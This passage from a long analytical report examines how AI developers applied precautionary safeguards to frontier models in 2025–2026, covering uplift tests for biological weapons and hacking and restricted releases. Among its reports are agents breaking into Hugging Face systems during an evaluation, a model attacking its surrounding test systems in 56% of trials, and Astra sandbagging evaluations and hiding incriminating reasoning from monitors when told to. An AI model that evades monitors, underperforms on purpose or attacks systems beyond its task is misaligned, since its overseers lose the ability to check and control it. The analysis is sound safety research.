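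Anterola and colleagues have tried a similar calculation for hacking. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, with ordinary public access, would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut it by about 98.5%, compared with 80% in the example above. They describe their inputs as illustrative guesses and say the evidence is weakest on how well access restrictions work. They found too little evidence to propose any figure for biology.

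The developer knows *C* best. Amodei estimates that classifiers cost close to 5% of the total for running some models, so a company that spent $1 billion a year running such models would spend about $50 million on classifiers. Two and a half years after its first policy, Anthropic thought ASL-3 had come at "reasonable costs", but it doubted that this would hold for higher levels. The harm to scientists and other users who lose access is much harder to measure, and *m* depends on what other developers do.

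### If other models give the same help

One company's caution achieves little if attackers can use another company's model. This objection predates the 2025 releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticised an earlier study of AI and pandemics for not analysing what an attacker could do without such models.

The objection is correct, and the rule includes *m* to account for it. But it can lead every company to the wrong decision. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, *p* is 5% for both, and the other figures are those in the example. If only one company protects its model, most attackers switch to the other, so *m* is 0.05 and the expected benefit is $20 million, less than the $50 million cost. If both protect their models, *m* is 0.5 and the expected benefit is $200 million, more than the joint cost of $100 million, so protection is worth the money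 only if both companies act.

Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which companies remove their classifiers to save money. So far, however, Anthropic reports that several companies have adopted biological-weapons classifiers similar to its own. A company that acts first may therefore raise *m* for everyone by showing that the measures are affordable. But others have not followed, and Amodei notes that nothing obliges a company to keep its classifiers.

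Open-weight models are a harder problem, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, and their makers cannot recall them. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched one that Anthropic released in June. AISI tested them on three new practice networks for hacking. In July it had estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Other estimates are similar. Barry puts the lag on hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI puts the lag across general abilities at an average of four months.

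If attackers depend on the protected model during a six-month lag and can get equal help elsewhere for the rest of the year, a crude estimate of *m* for that year is 0.5. With a four-month lag, it is about a third. Protecting a leading model early therefore delays attackers by months, and only if the developer has the protection in place from the first day. That delay can still be useful, because software makers can repair flaws and governments get some warning of what will soon be freely available. None of these lags measures help with biological weapons, where the gap could be shorter or longer.

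### Defenders and scientists

Restrictions also affect people who would use a model to prevent harm. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that wide release lets more defenders prepare, helps society understand what AI can do, and prevents the most capable models from being available only to a few companies. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it.

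The objection is strongest for hacking, because people have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Anterola and colleagues leave this benefit to defenders out of their estimate of $67.9 billion in expected harm. About 73% of that total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If better defence cancelled three quarters of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall by more than half, to $30.7 billion. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the remaining harm would still be large.

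Defenders have less to gain from unrestricted access in biology than in hacking. Amodei points out that a virus spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across large populations. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that refusals harm defenders less in biology than in hacking.

Some scientists still lose help with legitimate work. OpenAI trains its models to give the public high-level explanations of sensitive biology without laboratory detail, and it planned fuller access for vetted institutions. Anthropic keeps its filters narrow. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not trying to block every weapon that might kill people but was unlikely to cause a pandemic. Anthropic also exempts some vetted organisations from certain filters, but it offers these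 exemptions to organisations it already has a relationship with, so a small laboratory or a student may find it hard to get one. *C* should include what these people lose, even though it never appears in the developer's accounts.

### Risks inside the company

Protections that start at release don't cover the period before it, when only the developer has the model. METR lists what can go wrong in that period. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using a version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the restricted release.

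This is a good argument for starting some protections earlier, but not for leaving them out at release. METR still thinks testing before release will probably be necessary. It also wants developers to test models before wide internal use, monitor what staff and models do, and disclose dangerous abilities while a model is still private. Stronger security for model weights helps prevent theft at every stage, but it does less about the other two dangers.

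*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back can make the internal risks worse. The company can use its best model to build an even more capable one while the public sees only older models and has less reason to demand oversight. The paper therefore advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. This is a serious objection to withholding a model such as Mythos, but it hardly applies to Claude Opus 4, because the stronger protections allowed Anthropic to release that model sooner.

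### Protection without an end

A provisional measure can become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Anthropic first applied its precautionary treatment for biological and chemical weapons to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and still applied it to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues record. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High the same month.

Keeping the protections was reasonable, since the newer models were more capable and *p* had probably risen. But a developer that stops looking for better evidence cannot tell whether *p* is 2% or 60%. Both may be above its own break-even point, but what governments should require of everyone else is very different at 2% than at 60%. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. Its uncertainty justified its own safeguards but was a weak argument for action across the industry.

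More testing is worth paying for if the result could change what the developer does. If protection costs $50 million a year, a trial that costs as much as the $1.9 million laboratory study pays for itself if it has about a 4% chance of correctly showing that the developer can go without protection for a year. Timing is a bigger obstacle than money because most users may have moved to a newer model before the results arrive.

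## How were the first such releases decided in 2025?

Three companies released models under precautionary protection in 2025: Anthropic on 22 May, OpenAI on 17 July and Google DeepMind on 1 August. None of them knew whether its model could give amateurs serious help with biological or similar weapons.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's decision began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The company's Frontier Red Team tests a model and reports on its dangerous abilities, and its Alignment Stress Testing team then critiques the report. The first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were so hard to interpret that the two teams went back and forth several times before the company settled on ASL-2. The model had improved in every area they tested and had given people in trials some uplift. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, there was a "substantial probability"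 that the next model would need ASL-3.

After that release, Anthropic decided to give its next leading model, which became Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 protection whether or not tests showed that the model needed it. Testing was therefore unlikely to lower Opus 4's protection at launch, but Anthropic still had to check that ASL-3 was enough, because it may release a model under ASL-3 only after finding that the model doesn't need ASL-4. It also had to determine whether the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2. Anthropic therefore concentrated on ruling out the need for ASL-4 for both models and for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

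On four of the main biology tests, the two models compared as follows:

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8× |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.635 | 0.72 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
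| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had closer scores than their different safety levels suggest. On the second virology task, both were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation, and Sonnet 4 was in that zone on the first task too. They tied on the weapons questions. The case for treating them differently rested on the first virology task, the planning trial and the opinion of Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

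The planning trial may have understated Sonnet 4's uplift, because participants used an early version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the finished model. To reach the 2.8-fold threshold, the finished model would have had to give about 65% more uplift than the early version. That seems unlikely, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 1.53 under the same grading scheme. Anthropic planned more tests of Sonnet 4 but did not expect them to change the decision.

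Other results for Opus 4 were mixed. It matched or beat the human baseline on three of four public tests of laboratory skills but did much worse on the fourth, which involves reading scientific figures. In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every model could do one or the other, but none could do both.

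Anthropic had less evidence for ruling out ASL-4. For weapons, that level covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, such as help designing new weapons. One expert questioned versions of Opus 4 for two days and found them about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. On questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, but nobody knew what score would be worrying. Both new models scored clearly below the lower threshold on four of six computational biology tasks.

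Much of this amounts to an argument that Opus 4 was little better than its predecessor at the most advanced work. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of that argument, writing that gradual changes can hide when a model crosses a threshold, though it still considered Opus 4 far from ASL-4. The expert's findings support that view, but they come from one person.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on both models. Anthropic showed the two of them the best score that any version of each model had achieved during training, to avoid underestimating what the models could do. The results also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

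Anthropic applied both the ASL-3 security and deployment standards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls. The deployment measures combined classifier guards with slower monitoring and rewards for people who reported jailbreaks. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic explained in a footnote, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. This narrower scope matched the evidence, since Anthropic had itself tested only for biological risks and relied on government partners for the rest.

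### ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability threshold in biology. It said o3, a reasoning model already on the market, was still below that threshold. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the plan for safeguards. The company's leadership decides on high-risk launches, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

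A month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. Its underlying model was not a large advance. The product belongs to the same family as o3 and combines the existing abilities to search many sources and write a report, operate a web browser, and run code. It did about as well as earlier models on several of OpenAI's own biology tests, and its hacking scores were close to o3's.

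SecureBio found a clearer difference. Its testers judged the agent better than o3 on tasks that depend on retrieving and analysing several sources, and roughly level with it on tasks that gain little from doing so. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the questions were equally hard, a model with o3's average would get at least four right about one time in twenty. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any newer model in the comparison.

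Two virologists from SecureBio also spent about ten hours probing the agent. They could combine requests for background, experimental design, protocols and practical help in a single exchange more effectively than with earlier models. SecureBio's testers thought the agent was more accurate than o3 at finding the ways to cause the most harm with the least effort.

OpenAI's stated reason for caution was that several small gains can together take a model past the threshold. Anthropic had used small gains to argue the opposite when it ruled out ASL-4. OpenAI's reason is a good one for no longer comparing each model only with the last, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and not o3. OpenAI said its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, so it could have made the same argument for o3.

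SecureBio's findings offer a better explanation. An amateur trying to make a virus would have to gather and combine information from many places, and the agent was better at this than o3. The High threshold depends on what people can achieve with a model, so a product with better tools can cross it even if the model's own knowledge has barely changed.

OpenAI's preparations may also have influenced the timing, though the company did not give them as a reason. It had already tried early versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models, so treating the new product as High no longer meant a long delay. These trials also narrowed the practical difference between the two products, because they gave o3 some protections that its classification did not require.

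OpenAI went further in one respect than its High threshold required. That threshold covers help for novices, but experts had also warned OpenAI that a model could directly help trained people create, modify and use known biological threats. OpenAI put safeguards against this in place before launch too. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, monitored all of the agent's traffic and banned users who sought help with weapons. It also had security controls to protect the weights.

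OpenAI then tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, would help people with no background in biosafety. The participants took quizzes on making anthrax or the poison abrin, once with ordinary internet resources and once with the agent as well. On abrin, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect. Because the safeguards were on, the small differences are weak evidence about how much the unprotected model could have helped.

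### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* has a formal category for models that may be close to a threshold. It defines critical capability levels, which play the same role as capability thresholds, and pairs them with early warning evaluations. A model that reaches the "alert threshold" in these evaluations may be approaching a critical level and needs closer study.

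Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers, reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) defines this level as significant help for a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass casualty event, compared with what they could do without generative AI.

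Google DeepMind ran its full set of evaluations on Deep Think because the model differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had tested before. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests the company reported. It often answered open-ended questions in more detail, and some answers were precise enough that an attacker might be able to act on them. But it did not reliably complete all the difficult steps. Early results from outside testers also showed some progress, along with errors that only an expert would be likely to notice.

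Google DeepMind relied heavily on expert opinion, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages. Google DeepMind named this exercise and the model's general abilities as the main reasons for its finding. It needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level itself.

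The company released the model anyway, with extra measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and disable abusive accounts. Before launch, its internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which makes release decisions, reviewed a safety case (a structured argument that the protections are adequate for the risks).

Google DeepMind did not need to raise its security standard. Its protections for model weights already matched SL2, the second of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and its framework required no more than that for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Its new precaution therefore addressed only misuse, whereas Anthropic also had to strengthen its security.

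Google DeepMind had already been in a similar position with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although the company did not think it had reached the critical level. The company responded with safeguards and more frequent tests. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

### Later findings

None of the three companies appears to have published a final finding on whether its 2025 model crossed the threshold. Each company soon had newer models to assess, and the answer for the old one mattered less to its decisions.

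Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, still under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" (*System Card Addendum*, 2025). The model was not different enough from Opus 4 for the policy to require full testing again, but Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests. In February 2026, Anthropic still could not say for certain whether some of its models had passed the thresholds.

Anthropic was more confident about later models. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model had probably crossed a threshold called CB-1, which is defined very similarly to CBRN-3 but covers only chemical and biological weapons. If the summary is right, Anthropic's forecast in early 2025 that it would soon need ASL-3 was good. But Mythos Preview came out almost a year after Claude Opus 4 and was far more capable, so the finding is only weak evidence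 about whether Opus 4 itself needed the protection.

Anthropic does not seem to have reversed its decision on Claude Sonnet 4 either. It kept using both safety levels, and one of its risk reports described separate protections for ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. But any new model that matched Opus 4 on automated tests received ASL-3, so a later Sonnet model could receive ASL-3 instead of ASL-2 without anyone having shown that it was dangerous.

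The ASL-3 protections also had a gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with blocking classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's later disclosure that these classifiers had not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms. They were contractors, not ordinary customers, which probably reduced the risk, but any who wanted help with a weapon would have faced one less barrier.

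OpenAI still treated a leading model, GPT-5.5, as High in April 2026, but that does not mean it had found the definitive evidence it lacked for ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind also kept its system of critical levels and covered CBRN risks again in a separate safety report on a later model, Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Date (2025) | Threshold in doubt | Main evidence | Measures | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
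| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | CBRN-3 | 2.53× uplift in planning, high virology scores, concern among expert testers | ASL-3 security and deployment standards | No known final finding; Opus 4.1 also received ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | CBRN-3, which Anthropic judged the model had not reached | 1.70× uplift, smaller gains over Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-2 | No known reversal |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | High in biology and chemistry | Scores close to o3, but better at tasks that combine many sources | High safeguards against misuse, plus security controls | No known final finding; OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High |
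| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Alert threshold reached, mainly on expert testing and general ability | Extra safeguards against misuse; security already at SL2 | No known final finding; Google DeepMind assessed CBRN risks again for Gemini 3 Pro |

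## What changed in 2026, when the main worry became hacking?

Models became much better at hacking in late 2025. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, solved 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported these figures in December and said the company would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity.

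This was a mild form of early adoption. OpenAI promised to prepare for High models, but it did not promise to apply High safeguards to every new model, and it did not treat GPT-5.2-Codex as High. It also announced a trusted access programme to give vetted defenders some abilities that other users would not get. Such a programme was more urgent for hacking than for biology, because defenders often have to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to learn how dangerous a flaw is.

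### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was over the threshold, as had been the case when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

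OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully than in 2025. It had studied past attacks that caused severe harm by either route and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or escape notice. It chose a test for each skill. As with the biology quizzes, failing a test is a reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold, but a model that passes all three may still be below it. For example, the practice networks have no defenders to notice an intruder, and the consistency test covers only web applications.

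GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. The system card also reports results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench (consistency in attacking web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (whole operations on practice networks) | 53% | 80% |
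| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The clearest advance was on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, including three that no earlier model OpenAI listed had solved. Its predecessor solved eight. However, OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with only a 5% chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard 56% of the time.

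The evidence on consistency was weaker. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High, but the two models were only three percentage points apart on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three of 102 attempts. If the threshold lay between the two scores, the difference between passing and failing could easily have been due to chance.

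Irregular's results don't show a large general improvement either. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, although Irregular ran the two models with different tools. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in another Irregular test, which requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High was therefore weak, and OpenAI had good grounds only for claiming that its own tests could no longer rule this out.

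That was enough for OpenAI. Its framework did not require this, so in practice OpenAI applied the burden of proof that Anthropic had written into its own policy.

OpenAI's High threshold leaves out a lot of crime. The company's threat model covers sustained campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale theft, and puts phishing, simple malware and opportunistic ransomware in a separate category of conventional abuse. If Anterola and colleagues are roughly right that these ordinary crimes make up most of the added harm, a model could do considerable damage without coming near the threshold.

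OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex lightly. Anyone who logged in could use its hacking abilities by default. OpenAI used automated monitors to detect suspicious activity and, as its *Cyber Safety* explains, sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. People who often needed risky but possibly legitimate help, such as with complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to keep getting that help. Verified users could still lose access if they kept asking for harmful actions such as stealing data.

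Under this arrangement, most security workers could start at once, but so could an attacker, who might get some useful help before the monitors reacted. That risk seems worth taking for a model that might not have reached the threshold, but not for one that clearly had.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. His statement made the question sound settled, but OpenAI's own post that day said the company lacked definitive evidence of this.

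### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Two months later, on 7 April, Anthropic went much further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It offered the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software infrastructure. Their terms allow them to use it only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic made this choice outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no category for this danger. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed four risks: help with existing chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misalignment, and the automation of research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it expected the risk from new weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy would apparently have allowed a general release that Anthropic considered too dangerous.

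OpenAI's framework did have a threshold for hacking, and OpenAI had responded to it with a mostly open release. The two companies probably acted differently more because of their models than because of their rules. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed some practice tests, while Mythos Preview had broken real software. But the case illustrates a weakness of frameworks, which cover only the dangers their writers thought of or chose to include.

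Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of the model might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. This was the company's first such review. It was short compared with the biology trials, but most earlier safeguards had not applied at this stage.

The restriction had a loose condition for ending, because Anthropic itself would decide when it had been met. According to Just Security, a website on law and security policy, Anthropic wanted to release models of this class widely after making progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs".

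Just Security's analysis describes limited release to defenders as uniquely effective against hacking, because a model that finds flaws can help people repair them almost as readily as it can help attackers exploit them. A repair to a popular browser also protects everyone who installs it, including people who never get access to the model.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restriction was excessive because concentrating on keeping bad actors out gives a few companies more power over AI and distracts from strengthening the systems that attackers will target. The second point is a good one, since restricting access only buys time, but it is mainly a reason to use that time better. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have let attackers and defenders start at the same time, even though defenders also have to get other people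 to install their fixes.

The argument is stronger for organisations outside the programme. A hospital with old or unusual software may gain little from Glasswing, because no partner has a reason to look for flaws in that software. The hospital would need access to the model itself, or help from someone with access.

### One model in two forms

In June 2026, Anthropic made a model of the same class available to everyone. It released the model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards for hacking, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, the version for the Glasswing partners, had the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the hacking safeguards in place.

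When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in a restricted area, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. The same happens when the classifiers flag possible distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to involve a switch.

Under this design, a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal, so Anthropic deliberately let the safeguards catch harmless requests along with dangerous ones. The restriction mainly affected a few professions. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 for most requests in biology and chemistry, so a biologist could lose the better model for much of a working day, while a lawyer might never notice the restriction.

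The broad block in biology was itself a precaution. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research, and partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, without specific training, at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner. ASL-3 had served the same purpose for Claude Opus 4.

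Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* contrasted Anthropic's decision to withhold such a model in April, when no existing safeguards were good enough, with its decision to sell one in June. The model had not become less dangerous by then, since Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Axios also reported that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. At that speed, publishing a fix can help attackers break into any computer whose owner has not yet installed it.

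Anthropic extended its classifiers to cover hacking more broadly and tested them against outside attackers, who found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public reward programme, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

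Commercial motives may have helped too. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, and Anthropic expected very high demand. A company that withholds its best model forgoes most of that income, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that its safeguards are sufficient. Two months is quick for this kind of work, but Anthropic was extending classifiers it had already been running on its models for some time, so the speed alone is not evidence that it released the model too early.

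Within weeks the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to both models. They later returned in the same two forms.

### Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after expert assessments and a few days of test results.

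A model can meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in two ways:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Critical requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so this doubt affected work inside the company. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It isolated its testing environments, limited Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights, and monitored the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. The 2025 precautions had mostly concerned what customers could do with a finished model.

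OpenAI had another reason for delay besides the doubt about Astra. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its systems safer. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Because the two causes overlap, nobody outside the company can tell how long the test results alone would have delayed OpenAI.

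On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

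Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This evidence is much stronger than anything the developers had for biology in 2025, because the model had shown the dangerous ability itself. The question took 25 days to settle, whereas for Claude Opus 4 it was still open nine months after release.

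OpenAI still needed some judgment to reach its finding, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples come from one browser, one browser component and one operating system. These are among the most carefully defended programs in common use, so it is fairly safe to infer that a model that can break them can break many others. OpenAI's published evidence is also more relevant to the first way of meeting the threshold than to the second.

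Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI was protecting Astra more than its results had shown to be necessary. After the finding, its framework required that protection, so the release on 3 September was no longer precautionary in the sense used for Claude Opus 4. Ideally, precautionary treatment ends this way, with a clear answer while the model is still new. OpenAI could also no longer drop the measures by arguing that the danger was unproven.

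OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against harmful actions by the model itself. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with known kinds of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring systems provided a further barrier, and OpenAI made the model's behaviour more restrictive for users it considered high-risk.

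To examine the model's own actions, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

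OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported at launch that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade the monitors, and saw no sign that Astra did so unprompted in ordinary use. The result makes low scores from future models harder to trust, but it doesn't cast doubt on Astra's classification, which rested on high scores.

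OpenAI left Astra's full hacking abilities out of the public product. It first gave them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. The exploit test results came from a model with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. Astra users had to be approved before they received the full abilities, whereas in February OpenAI had let GPT-5.3-Codex users have the advanced abilities until their behaviour raised questions.

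### Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a lightweight model tuned to find and repair software flaws, and limited access to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). On 30 September, it extended this approach to its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon.

At first, Google gave only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts access to Argon. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company wanted to keep the model from hackers and was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) said the vetted experts got the model without its hacking guardrails. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access once the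 company was satisfied that Argon was robust.

On 13 October, after a short wait, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access to the model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The public version refuses harmful requests, and Google DeepMind monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops it if necessary.

Thirteen days is little time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them, so if the purpose was to give defenders a head start, it cannot have been a large one. A limited release also lets a developer see how a model behaves with real users before millions of people have it, and two weeks could be useful for that. Google had said it would gather feedback from the first testers before making Argon widely available.

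The defenders' more lasting advantage comes from the version of the model they can use. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to advanced models to high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Including healthcare providers partly addresses the worry about hospitals left outside Glasswing, because those in the program can look for weaknesses in their own systems, though they may not have staff with time to do it.

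### Kimi K3.1 Pro

None of these arrangements works for a developer that publishes its model's weights, but such a developer can still change what the model learns before publication.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

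Moonshot's measure doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Hacking draws on general skills in reading code, finding errors and working through long tasks, so a developer cannot remove most of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming.

The weights became public on 4 November, and even without the attack material the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests. Anyone with the weights could also restore some of that material by training the model further. Removing it is still worthwhile if doing so does little harm to legitimate users, because it slows down attackers who lack the skill or money to retrain the model. It is a much weaker precaution than trusted access, but it is the one Moonshot could take while still publishing the weights.

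### New models in November

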